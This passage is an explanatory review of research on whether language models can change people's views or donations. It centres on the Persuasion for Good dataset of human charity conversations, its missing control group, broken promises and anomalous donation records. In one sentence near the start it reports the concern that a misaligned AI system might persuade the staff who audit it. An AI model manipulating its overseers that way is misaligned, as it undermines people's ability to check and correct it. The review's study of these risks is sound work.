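# Can language models change people's views or donations in conversation? The Persuasion for Good experiment and the evidence since

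## The question, and what counts as being persuaded

A language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, having learned from a very large amount of human writing which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Asking whether a conversation with a language model can persuade people means asking both whether it can change what they think and whether it can change what they do, particularly with their own money.

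Research on donations draws heavily on *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which collected 1,017 typed conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, as groundwork for building a machine that could do the asking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that current models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders in text conversation.

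This matters because a campaign or lobbying firm with access to the best model could defeat a rival with the stronger case. Fraud has always been limited by the need for people to talk to victims, and a model removes that limit. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system whose aims differ from its developers' might win over the staff who audit it. The same ability has good uses too. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) mentions helping people to quit smoking and drawing them away from harmful conspiracy theories. A small charity that cannot afford fundraisers might also welcome a cheap model that can do their work.

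Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is sound, but we can't tell which one occurred from an experiment that records only whether people changed their views or donations.

### Attitude, intention and behaviour

"Persuaded" can mean a change in at least three things: attitude, intention or behaviour. An attitude is how far someone says they agree with or support something, usually on a numbered scale. An intention is what they say they will do. A behavioural outcome is something they actually do, such as giving money or signing a petition.

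Suppose a woman finishes a paid online survey and then chats with a model about a children's charity. She rates her support for the charity at 50 out of 100 before the chat and 80 after it. When the model asks if she would give £1 of her £2 pay, she says she will, but she then enters 0 in the donation box. The conversation moved her attitude by 30 points and produced a clear intention to give, but no donation. A conversation can also raise money without changing someone's mind. A man who rated the charity at 90 both before and after the chat may give £1 just because the model asked him.

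Psychologists have long known that attitudes, intentions and behaviour don't always change together. In the theory of planned behaviour, a standard model that *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* sets out, attitudes, social pressure and a sense of how easy the act would be all shape intentions, which then lead to behaviour. Each step only partly determines the next. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite reviews in which intentions account for only 18 to 23% of the variation in behaviour.

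Experiments that change people's intentions and then measure their behaviour are more informative about persuasion than studies that only compare people. In the comparisons, people with stronger intentions act on them fairly often, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When researchers raise people's intentions, the corresponding figures for behaviour are only 0.08 to 0.18. Conner and Norman conclude that medium-to-large changes in intention go with small-to-medium changes in behaviour. A likely reason is that people who already intend to do something also tend to have the habits and means to do it, which a persuader doesn't supply.

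Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticise a study of nearly 8,000 people whose title referred to motivating "action" on climate change, although it measured what people said they intended to do. They cite another study in which only 12.8% of the households that planned to protect themselves against heat stress went on to do so. More importantly, they argue that even if people with strong intentions usually acted on them, it would not follow that the message that raises intentions most also raises behaviour most, so researchers have to measure both effects.

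Whether an intervention appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The largest gains were 2.3% for beliefs about climate change and 12.1% for the intention to share information. The only outcome that required effort was a task that earned planted trees. No intervention increased the work people did on it, and several reduced it.

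### Why a claim of persuasion needs a control group

Suppose 1,000 people talk with a model that asks for a donation, and 600 of them give. The model can't be credited with all 600 donors, because some of them would have given to any charity that put a donation box in front of them, and we can't tell from the total how many.

A control group solves this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to either the persuasive conversation or no persuasion, then offer everyone the same chance to give. Random assignment means the two groups should be about equally generous, well off and fond of children to begin with. The treatment effect of the conversation is the average outcome of those assigned to persuasion minus the average outcome of the control group. If 60% of those assigned to persuasion give, compared with 450 of 1,000 people in the control group, the effect is 60% minus 45%, or 15 percentage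 points.

A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, and it is easy to confuse with a percentage change. If the share of people who donate goes from 45% to 60%, it rises by 15 percentage points, but a press release could truthfully describe this as "33% more donors". Among 1,000 people, a 15-point rise is a net gain of 150 donors. The model may have persuaded 200 people to give and put off 50 others who would otherwise have given.

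Group size also matters, because two random groups always differ somewhat by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual margin of error (the 95% confidence interval) around that 15-point effect runs from about 11 to 19 points. With 100 in each, the same percentages would give a range from about 1 to 29 points, so the persuader could be very effective or nearly useless.

In published results, "percentage points" can refer to several different quantities, such as the share of people who gave or a shift on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. In the donation experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, it refers to the share of a £1 bonus that people handed over, so one point equals an extra penny per person on average. The share of people who give can fall without changing the sum raised. If ten people give 50p each under one persuader and five give £1 each under another, the charity receives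 £5 either way.

The better experiments have the control group chat too, about something irrelevant, so that the effects of chatting itself cancel out when the groups are compared. If the control group did nothing, those effects could be mistaken for persuasion. People who have just chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes may be tired or amused, or feel that they have worked harder for their pay. The less patient among them may have quit halfway, leaving a more obliging group behind. Any of this could change how much they give. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave their control group an AI conversation on fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

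An effect measured against a chat about fluoride includes the influence of everything the persuasive conversation added, even the bare mention of the charity, so it does not show that the model argued well. A single line reading "please give" might have achieved part of the effect. Testing this requires another comparison group that sees only that line.

### Why researchers count donations

A donation has two advantages as a measure of persuasion. It is counted in pounds or dollars, so nobody has to decide what a move from "slightly agree" to "agree" amounts to. It also costs the giver money, so people are less likely to donate just to be polite than to tick a kinder box on a questionnaire.

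The researcher can also observe the behaviour directly, which avoids relying on people's own reports. Conner and Norman report that intention and people's sense of control over the behaviour together explained 26% of the variation in self-reported exercise, but 12% when exercise was measured objectively. Self-reports evidently lean towards what people intended to do.

Economists have used small gifts in this way for decades, mostly in the dictator game. One player receives a sum of money and decides how to divide it with a recipient, who must accept the split. *Effort Expenditure Reduces Prosocial Decision‐Making* explains that the game serves as a laboratory stand-in for charitable giving because players lose whatever they give away.

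*Neural correlates of economic game playing* recounts three versions of the game. When the experimenter handed people $10, only 21% kept all of it. A later team made players confident of their anonymity, and 64% kept everything. Another team kept the anonymity but made people earn the money first, and 95% kept everything. These were separate experiments in which the recipient was an anonymous stranger, so the percentages are weak evidence about gifts to a famous charity. But they show how far giving can depend on who is watching and where the money came from, and both concerns apply throughout the donation experiments.

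### Pleasing the experimenter

People in a study know they are being studied, and they may guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argue more broadly that scrutiny, setting and the way researchers select participants all shape how people choose in a laboratory. In Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt gives the example of a church collection, where he would be a little more generous if the Pope were passing the hat. Levitt and List also expect the small sums typical of experiments to make people look kinder than they would be with more at stake.

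*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) measured how much participants change their behaviour to match what they think researchers want. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, including the dictator game, the researchers told some participants that they expected them to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If the unspoken pressure in an ordinary study is weaker than these open hints, people's natural behaviour must lie between the two results. The hints moved behaviour by about 0.13 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread). A blunter version, which included the words "You will do us a favor", moved it by about 0.6.

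For a yes-or-no outcome such as giving, where close to half of people say yes, one standard deviation is roughly 50 percentage points. An effect the size of the hint's would then be 6 or 7 points, and one the size of the favour's about 30. The hint would account for less than half of the invented 15-point effect above, and the favour would account for all of it. The conversion is rough because both figures are averages over tasks that mostly had nothing to do with charity.

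A persuasion experiment probably falls between the two. Nobody from the research team asks for a favour, but the participant spends several minutes with a chat partner, supplied by the researchers, who is plainly trying to persuade them. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues told their models not to reveal this aim, though it is doubtful how well the models could hide it during a long conversation about the merits of one petition. The control group does not solve the problem, because people who have been chatting about fluoride cannot guess that a donation is wanted until the donation box appears. Measuring again much later is a better check. In their comparison of models with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that changes of view which persist for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear.

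### Money that arrived five minutes ago

The other worry is that people are freer with a windfall than with their wages or savings. This is known as the house-money effect, after gamblers who bet more boldly with money they have just won from the casino. Dan (2025), in *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, pooled 36 studies of the effect. Across those that measured amounts, people with windfall money spent or risked 0.37 standard deviations more. The effect was larger in questionnaires (0.51) and laboratories (0.43) than in field settings (0.17), where it was not statistically significant. Dan also found signs of publication bias, which suggest the true effect is smaller.

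Pay from an online study is an awkward case because it is neither a windfall nor savings. Participants worked for it, and 95% kept everything in the last dictator game, which suggests that people guard what they have earned. An unexpected bonus on top of the pay is much closer to a windfall. Clingingsmith, in *Mental Accounts and the Marginal Propensity to Give*, found that givers treat earned and windfall income as partly separate, so asking participants to donate part of their wage doesn't measure quite the same generosity as asking for part of a bonus. Neither measures their willingness to give money they had before the study.

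This worry undermines a treatment effect less than the worry about pleasing people does. Both groups hold the same easy money, so the extra generosity raises donations in both and largely cancels out when they are compared. But people may also be easier to persuade to give away easy money, in which case a 15-point effect on a £1 bonus would shrink if the £1 came from their own bank accounts.

### The kinds of evidence

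Evidence on the two halves of the question comes from several kinds of research. Recorded conversations show what persuaders wrote and what people gave afterwards. Prediction studies test whether a person or program can tell from the text of such conversations who will give. In simulations, a language model plays the donor, which makes it easy to run thousands of trials but leaves open whether real people would do the same with real money. Randomised experiments compare people who encounter a persuader with a control group, and are the best source of evidence on cause and effect. Observation over weeks or months shows whether a change lasts and whether anything similar happens among people who aren't paid to chat.

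## How the Persuasion for Good experiment was run

Wang and colleagues wanted to build a program that could persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person. They started by recording humans doing the same job. In all 1,017 conversations in Persuasion for Good, both sides were people typing to each other, and no language model acted as a persuader.

Wang and colleagues' interest in tailoring comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in social psychology that says people engage with a persuasive message when they have the motivation and ability to think about it. An appeal should therefore do better if it fits how the listener already sees the world, and adding the listener's name is not enough. When they published the work in July 2019, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence, they described two questions as open. They wanted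 to know how people's backgrounds affect whether they give, and which arguments work best on which people. Both questions require detailed information about the participants, so the experiment began with a long questionnaire.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and collected conversations over two months. The charity was always Save the Children, which they chose because it is one of the best known in the world.

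Before chatting, each participant answered 62 questions about themselves. Twenty-five measured the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Another 23 covered moral foundations, or how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and freedom. Ten covered the values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as benevolence, tradition, power and hedonism, and the last four covered whether people decide by reasoning or by intuition. The answers gave each person 23 scores: five for personality, six for moral foundations, ten for values and two for decision style.

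*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by largely the same group, used the same four questionnaires and reported that the whole task took about 15 minutes, more than half of it spent on surveys. Answering questions about caring for others before the chat may have made people more generous when they were asked to donate. Everyone answered those questions, so the data can't show whether they had this effect.

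The two participants were then randomly assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee, so persuaders who liked to tell sad stories were not systematically paired with more sympathetic partners. But persuaders could adapt to their partners' replies, so an argument that often precedes a donation may just be one that people use on partners who are already keen to give. The experiment also had no control group. Every persuadee talked to a persuader, so nobody knows how many would have donated without that conversation.

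Persuaders knew that they had to get their partner to donate part of their pay. They received tips on persuasion strategies with example sentences, which probably influenced the arguments they used. Persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. The human persuaders were online workers, some of whom may never have asked a stranger for money before.

Each participant had to complete at least 10 turns. A turn was one message from each side, and each message could contain several sentences. Wang and colleagues encouraged the pairs to continue until they reached an agreement, but conversations averaged 10.43 turns, so most pairs must have stopped almost as soon as the rules let them. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, counted 10,600 persuader messages and 10,332 persuadee messages, or about 20 per conversation. They classed about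 a fifth of the persuaders' messages as greetings or acknowledgements rather than attempts to persuade.

After the chat, both people privately typed the amount they wanted to donate. A persuadee could agree to donate during the conversation and then enter zero without the persuader finding out, and many did. A final survey asked about age, income and other background details, and about how engaged people had been in the conversation.

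Participants could give no more than their payment for the task, but it is unclear how much that was. In the sample conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader treats $0.30 as the full reward. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a conversation in which the persuader says the partner can give up to $2. A description of a model trained on the data, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also gives the range as $0 to $2. Either the payment changed during the two months or some participants were mistaken about it.

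### Who took part and how many gave

Each of the 1,017 conversations had two participants, but only 1,285 people took part, so some did so more than once. Repeat participants might have guessed what the chat was for. When Wang and colleagues later analysed 300 of the conversations, they kept only each person's first completed task, which left 252 different persuadees.

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) donated and 472 did not. Of the persuaders, 424 (42%) donated. The 12-point difference is not a reliable measure of the effect of persuasion, because the persuaders were not a true control group. Nobody was trying to persuade them, but they had just spent ten turns arguing for a donation, often while promising one of their own, and this could have made them more or less generous. Published figures for the average donation conflict, so the share who donated is the safer figure to report.

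Persuaders also wrote longer messages, at about 23 words each against 16 for persuadees.

### A sample conversation

Wang and colleagues print one conversation in full. The persuader begins by asking whether the other person is interested in protecting children's rights. The coders labelled this a source-related inquiry, which is a question about whether someone knows the charity, although the persuader has not yet named it. The persuadee is interested and asks what the persuader has in mind. The persuader introduces Save the Children and its work on health, education and safety, which is a credibility appeal. The persuadee wonders if this is the group through which people used to "sponsor" a child.

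The persuader then writes four sentences in a row. Two are further credibility appeals, giving a link to the charity's website and saying that it works all over the world. The other two are emotional appeals about the violence that Syrian children face, including a claim that the fighting killed or injured 1,000 children in the first two months of 2018. The persuadee replies that growing up in a war zone must be terrible. The persuader then returns to the question about sponsorship and confirms that the charity offers it.

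The persuadee then asks whether the persuader has a connection with the organisation. The persuader doesn't, but plans to donate part of the survey payment. This is self-modelling, in which the persuader sets an example. The persuader then gives donation information, explaining that the research team will pass on the money and that it will come out of each participant's reward. The persuader asks for a donation only after this, and the persuadee immediately replies, "I am willing to match your donation."

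The persuader makes good use of this offer, saying that if the persuadee gives the full $0.30, the persuader will have "no moral right to donate less". The persuadee calls that kind and mentions running a small NGO with their husband in the Philippines, where a little money buys a lot. The persuader agrees that small sums can mean a lot in poor countries and asks for confirmation. They settle on $0.30 each, which the persuadee says is "a whole lot of rice and flour".

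This persuadee helped to run a charity, so they were likely to give 30 cents to children with or without the statistics from Syria. Neither the persuader nor the persuadee asked whether the money might do more good at the NGO in the Philippines. Other persuadees were warier. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) quotes one who asked whether the persuader gave to Save the Children. The persuader said yes and called it a great charity, and the persuadee answered, "Some charities are run better than others."

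### The ten persuasion strategies

Wang and colleagues sorted the persuaders' sentences into ten persuasion strategies. Seven are appeals, which try to change the persuadee's mind or decision directly. The other three are inquiries, questions that help the persuader build a relationship and find out which appeals might suit the persuadee. The examples below are theirs, and the last column gives the number of sentences with each label in the 300 conversations.

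| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence that a gift will help | "Your donation could possible go to this problem" | 325 |
| Emotional appeal | Tells a story or stirs up empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or credentials to earn trust | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 |
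| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request so as to make a larger one later | "sometimes even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
| Self-modelling | Promises to give, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how to give and where the money goes | "The research team will collect all donations" | 362 |
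| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinions or expectations about the task | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own relevant experience | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |

Credibility appeals made up 30% of the sentences that contained a strategy. They came mostly early in conversations, while donation information came later and logical and emotional appeals clustered in the middle. Questions about whether the persuadee knew the charity rarely appeared after the third turn.

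Some of the labels are broader than their names suggest. In psychology, foot-in-the-door means making a small request to prepare someone for a bigger one. In the sample conversation, the label covers the persuader's remark that small sums go a long way, but the persuader had already suggested the full $0.30, so there was no larger request to come. A sentence telling the persuadee to feel proud of their decision is given as an example of a logical appeal, though it contains little argument.

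The remaining 1,737 of the 4,313 labelled sentences contained no strategy. They include greetings, thanks and every direct request for a donation. Wang and colleagues didn't count requests as a strategy because every persuader has to make one, so requests can't explain why some conversations end in a donation and others don't. That is reasonable, but it means the labels can't be used to measure how much people gave simply because they were asked.

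### How people labelled the conversations

Wang and colleagues had coders label 300 conversations, the annotated subset. The coders labelled each sentence separately because about half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. When a sentence used more than one strategy, the researchers kept only the most prominent one for the automatic classifier.

The researchers drafted the labels from theories of persuasion and a reading of 10 random conversations. Four research assistants then coded 10 conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. After two more rounds of practice on another five conversations, their agreement passed 0.70 for every category on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders then divided up the remaining conversations, so most of the labels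 in the annotated subset rest on one person's judgement, and the agreement figure comes from a small practice set.

The coders also labelled what persuadees wrote, such as questions about the charity, reactions for and against donating, and agreement or refusal. When a persuadee named an amount during the chat, the coders recorded it, which later made it possible to compare promised and actual donations.

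Later researchers have found it hard to reproduce this level of agreement. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, compared a GPT-4 model's judgements of the strategies in these conversations with a human annotator's, and found agreement of only 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. Petrova and colleagues had language models relabel every persuader message using a finer scheme of 41 strategies. Even after collapsing both schemes into appeals, inquiries and everything else, they got a kappa of only 0.507 between the models' labels and the 2019 ones. Part of the gap must come from the method, since they gave each message one label, while the original coders labelled each sentence. But distinguishing a logical appeal from a credibility appeal, for example, takes judgement, so results that depend on exactly where that line falls deserve some caution.

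### A program to recognise the strategies

A persuasive machine would need to recognise strategies before it could choose among them, so Wang and colleagues trained a program to label each of a persuader's sentences with one of the ten strategies or "non-strategy". The program did not predict who would donate.

The program was a small neural network trained on labelled examples. It took in the words of the sentence, the persuadee's previous message, the position in the conversation, a score for positive or negative feeling, and patterns of individual characters. Wang and colleagues split the annotated subset into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four.

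The program chose the right label for 74.8% of sentences. "Persuasion for Good" gives 18.1% as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but this seems to be a mistake. The non-strategy label accounts for 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences, so always guessing it would be right 40% of the time. The program did better than that, but by a smaller margin than the paper's comparison implies.

Accuracy also overstates the performance of a program that does well on common labels and badly on rare ones. Macro F1 corrects for this. Each label gets an F1 score, which combines the share of the program's uses of the label that were correct with the share of the label's sentences that it found. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 779 credibility appeals. The program's macro F1 was 59.6%. It often confused personal stories with emotional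 appeals. It also often confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeals, and a sentence claiming that even five cents could help save a child's life fits both.

Giving the program the rest of the conversation hardly improved its results. A version with only the sentence as input reached 74.3% accuracy and 59.0% macro F1. Wang and colleagues suspected that the messages were too long and complicated for their program to summarise well. Chen and colleagues tried more than a dozen designs built on RoBERTa, a stronger language model of the time, and got macro F1 scores between 63.3% and 65.5% on the persuaders' sentences. Context again added only a point or two.

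Researchers can now ask a general-purpose language model to label conversations without training it for the task, as Petrova and colleagues did. The 2019 labels are still in use. For example, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) includes several of them in its instructions to models that play the persuader.

### The conditions for a machine persuader

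Wang and colleagues thought that anyone building a persuasive machine should decide what it is for before working on how well it persuades, and that it should benefit the person being persuaded. They chose donations as a first step because the task is fairly simple and helps children. But a donation benefits the children at the donor's expense, so it doesn't fit their principle well. Their other suggestion, a program to help people who want to exercise more, fits better.

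The researchers also set conditions for using such a system outside the laboratory. People should know that they are talking to a machine and be able to contact the humans behind it. The operators should explain why they are collecting personal information and analysing people's psychology, obtain active consent, and keep monitoring the conversations for inappropriate or discriminatory replies. Consent matters especially when the persuasion is tailored, because a program can use information about someone's anxiety or soft-heartedness to harm them as easily as to help them.

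Wang and colleagues don't say whether people should know that the machine is trying to persuade them, as well as that it is a machine. In their own experiment, persuadees didn't know when the chat began that their human partners would try to persuade them. Someone could meet the disclosure condition by putting the word "bot" beside the program's name, without disclosing the bot's purpose.

Soon afterwards, Shi and colleagues built the group's first machine persuader, a rule-based chatbot named Jessie that asked people to donate to Save the Children. Jessie drew its appeals from messages the human persuaders had written, but did little of the tailoring that had motivated the project. It used the appeals in the same order with everyone, because Shi and colleagues judged that the 2019 data had shown no significant interaction between appeals and personalisation.

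## What the recorded donation does and does not measure

Both the human conversations and the trials of Jessie ended with the persuadee deciding how much to give. In Persuasion for Good, 54% of persuadees entered an amount above zero. That figure includes anyone who would have given without being persuaded, so it isn't the persuaders' success rate.

### The missing control group

The experiment had no control group, so we can't tell from the 2019 data how many of these workers would have given anyway. If 48% would have, the conversation raised the share who gave by 6 percentage points and, assuming it put nobody off, eight in nine of the donors would have given without it. If the figure was 30%, the effect was 24 points. If it was 60%, the persuaders put off more people than they won over.

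Of the 1,017 persuadees, 54% donated after persuasion, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That estimate is reasonably precise, but collecting more conversations of the same kind would not show how many people would have donated without persuasion.

Even with a control group, Wang and colleagues would have needed far more people to detect a 6-point effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments would find a statistically significant difference. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

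n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who give in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 54% and 48%, the formula gives about 1,085 people per group. The experiment would therefore need about 2,200 people deciding whether to donate, plus persuaders for half of them. If Wang and colleagues had put half of their 1,017 persuadees in a control group, they would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference of this size. Doubling the difference would cut the number of people needed to about a quarter.

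Leaving out the control group made sense for their purpose, because it would have cost money without producing persuasive conversations to learn from. Shi and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested Jessie on 790 people. They varied the bot's displayed name and the questions it asked, but everyone got the appeals, even the people who got no questions. They could therefore compare versions of Jessie but not tell how many people would have given without it. Hackenburg and colleagues did include a control group in their later donation experiment.

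### Promises and gifts

In the annotated subset, Wang and colleagues identified 236 persuadees who agreed to donate during the chat. Of these, 88 then gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said and 7 gave more. The paper gives these as 43%, 11% and 3%, which imply a group of about 205, whereas 88 is 37% of 236. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have removed people's repeat conversations before calculating the percentages. The same step cut the annotated subset from 300 persuadees to 252. On either count, more than a third of the people who agreed to donate kept all their pay.

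Saying no to someone who has spent ten messages describing children in danger is uncomfortable. After the ten required turns, agreeing to donate was also the quickest way to end the conversation, and the persuadee could go back on that promise in private.

Scoring these conversations by what people said inflates the results. About 79% of the persuadees in the annotated subset agreed to give, while only 54% of those in the full dataset gave. Chen and colleagues noted that the data also record the donation, but they counted a conversation as successful if the persuadee agreed to donate, which includes the 88 people who agreed but gave nothing.

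In *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022) trained a program to judge, partway through a conversation, whether it was heading for a donation. They used an automatic text search to find persuadees who had promised a sum and then given nothing, and dropped those conversations. They also dropped conversations with donations outside the permitted range, which they gave as $0 to $2, leaving 751 of the 1,017. These exclusions make the link between what people say and what they give easier to learn, but a program trained without broken promises will overestimate how likely a promise is to be kept.

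Sanders and colleagues also doubted that the donation alone was a fair measure of success, because a friendly and interested persuadee might be unable to afford a gift. They instead used an acceptability score, which combines the donation with other information about the conversation, such as how positive its language was. Each added factor is weighted by how closely it correlated with donations in the training data. Their doubt about the donation is reasonable, but the added factors include both people's personality scores from the questionnaire, so a persuadee with the traits of a typical donor gives the persuader a better score before the conversation starts.

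### How much people gave

Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35. Using the released data, Petrova and colleagues calculate an average of $2.17 across all persuadees and $4.05 among those who gave. A few very large entries probably explain the difference. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* that recorded donations ranged from $0 to $700, though people usually gave around $2.

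Nobody could have given $700, since donations were capped at the payment for the task. That one entry adds 69 cents to the average across 1,017 persuadees, almost twice the $0.35 average that Wang and colleagues published. They must have removed or corrected the entry before calculating their average, or used different data.

Zeng and colleagues removed every conversation with a donation above $20 and kept 997, so they seem to have removed 20. One of those entries was $700 and the other 19 were each more than $20, so together they come to at least $1,080, about half of the roughly $2,200 total that Petrova and colleagues' average implies. The other 997 persuadees then entered at most $1.13 on average, and probably less. Any comparison of average amounts between two groups of conversations therefore depends heavily on which group includes the $700 entry.

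The published papers don't explain these entries. Some people may have typed the amount in cents instead of dollars, so 50 cents was recorded as $50. Others seem not to have understood where the money would come from. Jaipersaud and colleagues reprint a conversation in which the persuadee asked if the money would come automatically out of their pay cheques. The persuader could only guess how the researchers would collect it. The persuadee then promised $5, and the persuader pointed out that this was much more than the study paid. In another conversation, the persuadee offered $5, raised it to $10 after looking at the charity's website, and described this as 5% of their weekly income.

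The size of the payment is uncertain. The $0.30 in the sample conversation can't have been everyone's full reward, because the average gift of $0.35 would then have been more than anyone could give. Most of the evidence points to $2. A persuader quoted by Jaipersaud and colleagues gives that figure, and a persuadee complains of having already spent half an hour on a two-dollar task. Shi and colleagues offered $2 in their follow-up, and *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* also gives its persuadees $2. Later researchers may have copied the figure from one another, but the workers in the original chats were talking about their own pay. If the $0.35 is an average over all persuadees, donors gave about 65 cents each on average, or about a third of a $2 payment, which is believable.

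The published accounts do not establish the exact payment or whether Save the Children received the money. Wang and colleagues say that the task involved real incentives, and persuaders told their partners that the research team would pass the donations on. But Wang and colleagues call the figure people typed the "intended donation amount", and they don't mention a transfer or a total when describing the procedure. For the study of persuasion, participants' beliefs matter more than what the researchers did afterwards, and most persuadees had good reason to believe that entering a donation would cost them money.

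Partly because of these problems, researchers who start from the same 1,017 conversations have ended up studying different outcomes.

| Work | Outcome | Conversations used |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the persuadee gave anything | 252 for the analysis of strategies |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the persuadee agreed to give during the chat | 300 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Donation of $0 to $2, combined with other measures and leaving out broken promises | 751 |
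| Zeng and colleagues | Amount given, up to $20 | 997 |
| Petrova and colleagues | Whether the persuadee gave, and how much | 1,017 |
| Labruna and colleagues | Amount given, from $0 to $700 | 1,017 |

The share of people who gave is the most robust of these outcomes, because an entry of $700 counts as one donor, like any other donation. If none of the 20 people who entered more than $20 meant to give, the share would fall only from 54% to 52%. The drawback is that this measure treats a donation of one cent the same as a donation of the full payment.

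### Small sums, paid workers and one charity

The $2 maximum hides differences among generous people, since the recorded donation can't distinguish someone who would have given $50 from someone who would have stopped at $2. But $2 may not have been trivial for everyone. The persuadee who complained about the half-hour task, which paid $4 an hour, described himself as retired on a limited income, with a wife who was losing her health insurance. "Pennies matter to me," he wrote in the conversation, which Jaipersaud and colleagues reprint. He looked into the charity while waiting for replies and settled on 50 cents.

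Every persuader asked for donations to Save the Children, a famous charity. People who already liked it needed little persuading, and an obscure charity or a divisive cause might have done much worse. A gift to one charity can also reduce giving to another. Shi and colleagues print a conversation from the trial of Jessie in which a user who already gave to a local rescue mission and an animal shelter gave the full $2 to Save the Children. If this donor later gave the shelter $2 less, charities as a whole gained nothing, but the recorded donation would not show that.

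The participants had more practice with this kind of conversation than ordinary donors. Of the 2,034 places in the conversations, 749 (37%) were filled by people who had already taken part. The 1,017 decisions therefore aren't fully independent, and the margin of error is probably somewhat wider than 3 points. First-time participants might also have known the format from elsewhere. In one of the reprinted conversations, the two workers discuss giving to charity through other online tasks, and the persuader claims to donate much of the bonuses from different studies.

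Persuadees could also be wrong about who was asking. In another conversation, the persuadee asks whether the persuader is a fellow worker or an administrator of the task. The persuader, actually another participant, claims to be an administrator, and the persuadee immediately offers 50 cents. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the people who post tasks can reject work and withhold payment, so someone who thinks an administrator is asking has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with helping children. The dataset records a donation whatever the reason. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tells its model persuaders never to invent facts, but Wang and colleagues mention no such rule for their human persuaders.

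Persuadees typed their amount straight after the chat, with the appeals fresh in their minds, so a gift doesn't show that they still cared about the charity a week later. The record also leaves out anything they gave later. The persuadee who believed the supposed administrator, for example, planned to look at the charity's website after work and see what else they could do, but nobody knows whether they did.

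### Why the donation is better evidence than a promise

These limits are serious, but other common measures of persuasion have worse ones. Labruna and colleagues used two other collections of arguments alongside Persuasion for Good. In one, readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. In the other, users of a Reddit forum marked the replies that had changed their minds. People lose nothing by exaggerating in either case, whereas a persuadee who entered a $1 donation could expect to lose $1.

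The broken promises are the best evidence that persuadees took the donation box seriously. If they had thought the amount was hypothetical, those who had agreed to donate would have had little reason to type zero. Some may have been rushing to finish, but the 22 who gave less than they had promised must have thought about the number. A study that recorded only stated intentions would have counted all 110 as giving what they had promised. The difference showed because persuadees entered the amount where their partner couldn't see it, though the researchers could see every entry.

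Assigning roles at random also helps. People who stop to talk to a fundraiser in the street are probably more generous than those who walk past, whereas persuadees in this experiment didn't choose their role. Random assignment also means that the 12-point gap between persuadees and persuaders is a causal effect, though only of having one role rather than the other.

The 54% is the share of the 1,017 conversations after which the persuadee privately entered a donation above zero for Save the Children, to be taken from their small payment for the task. Persuadees were paid online workers who had just exchanged about ten messages each way with another worker whose job was to get a donation. It is unknown how many of those who chose to give did so because of the conversation.

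## Which arguments and which people went with giving

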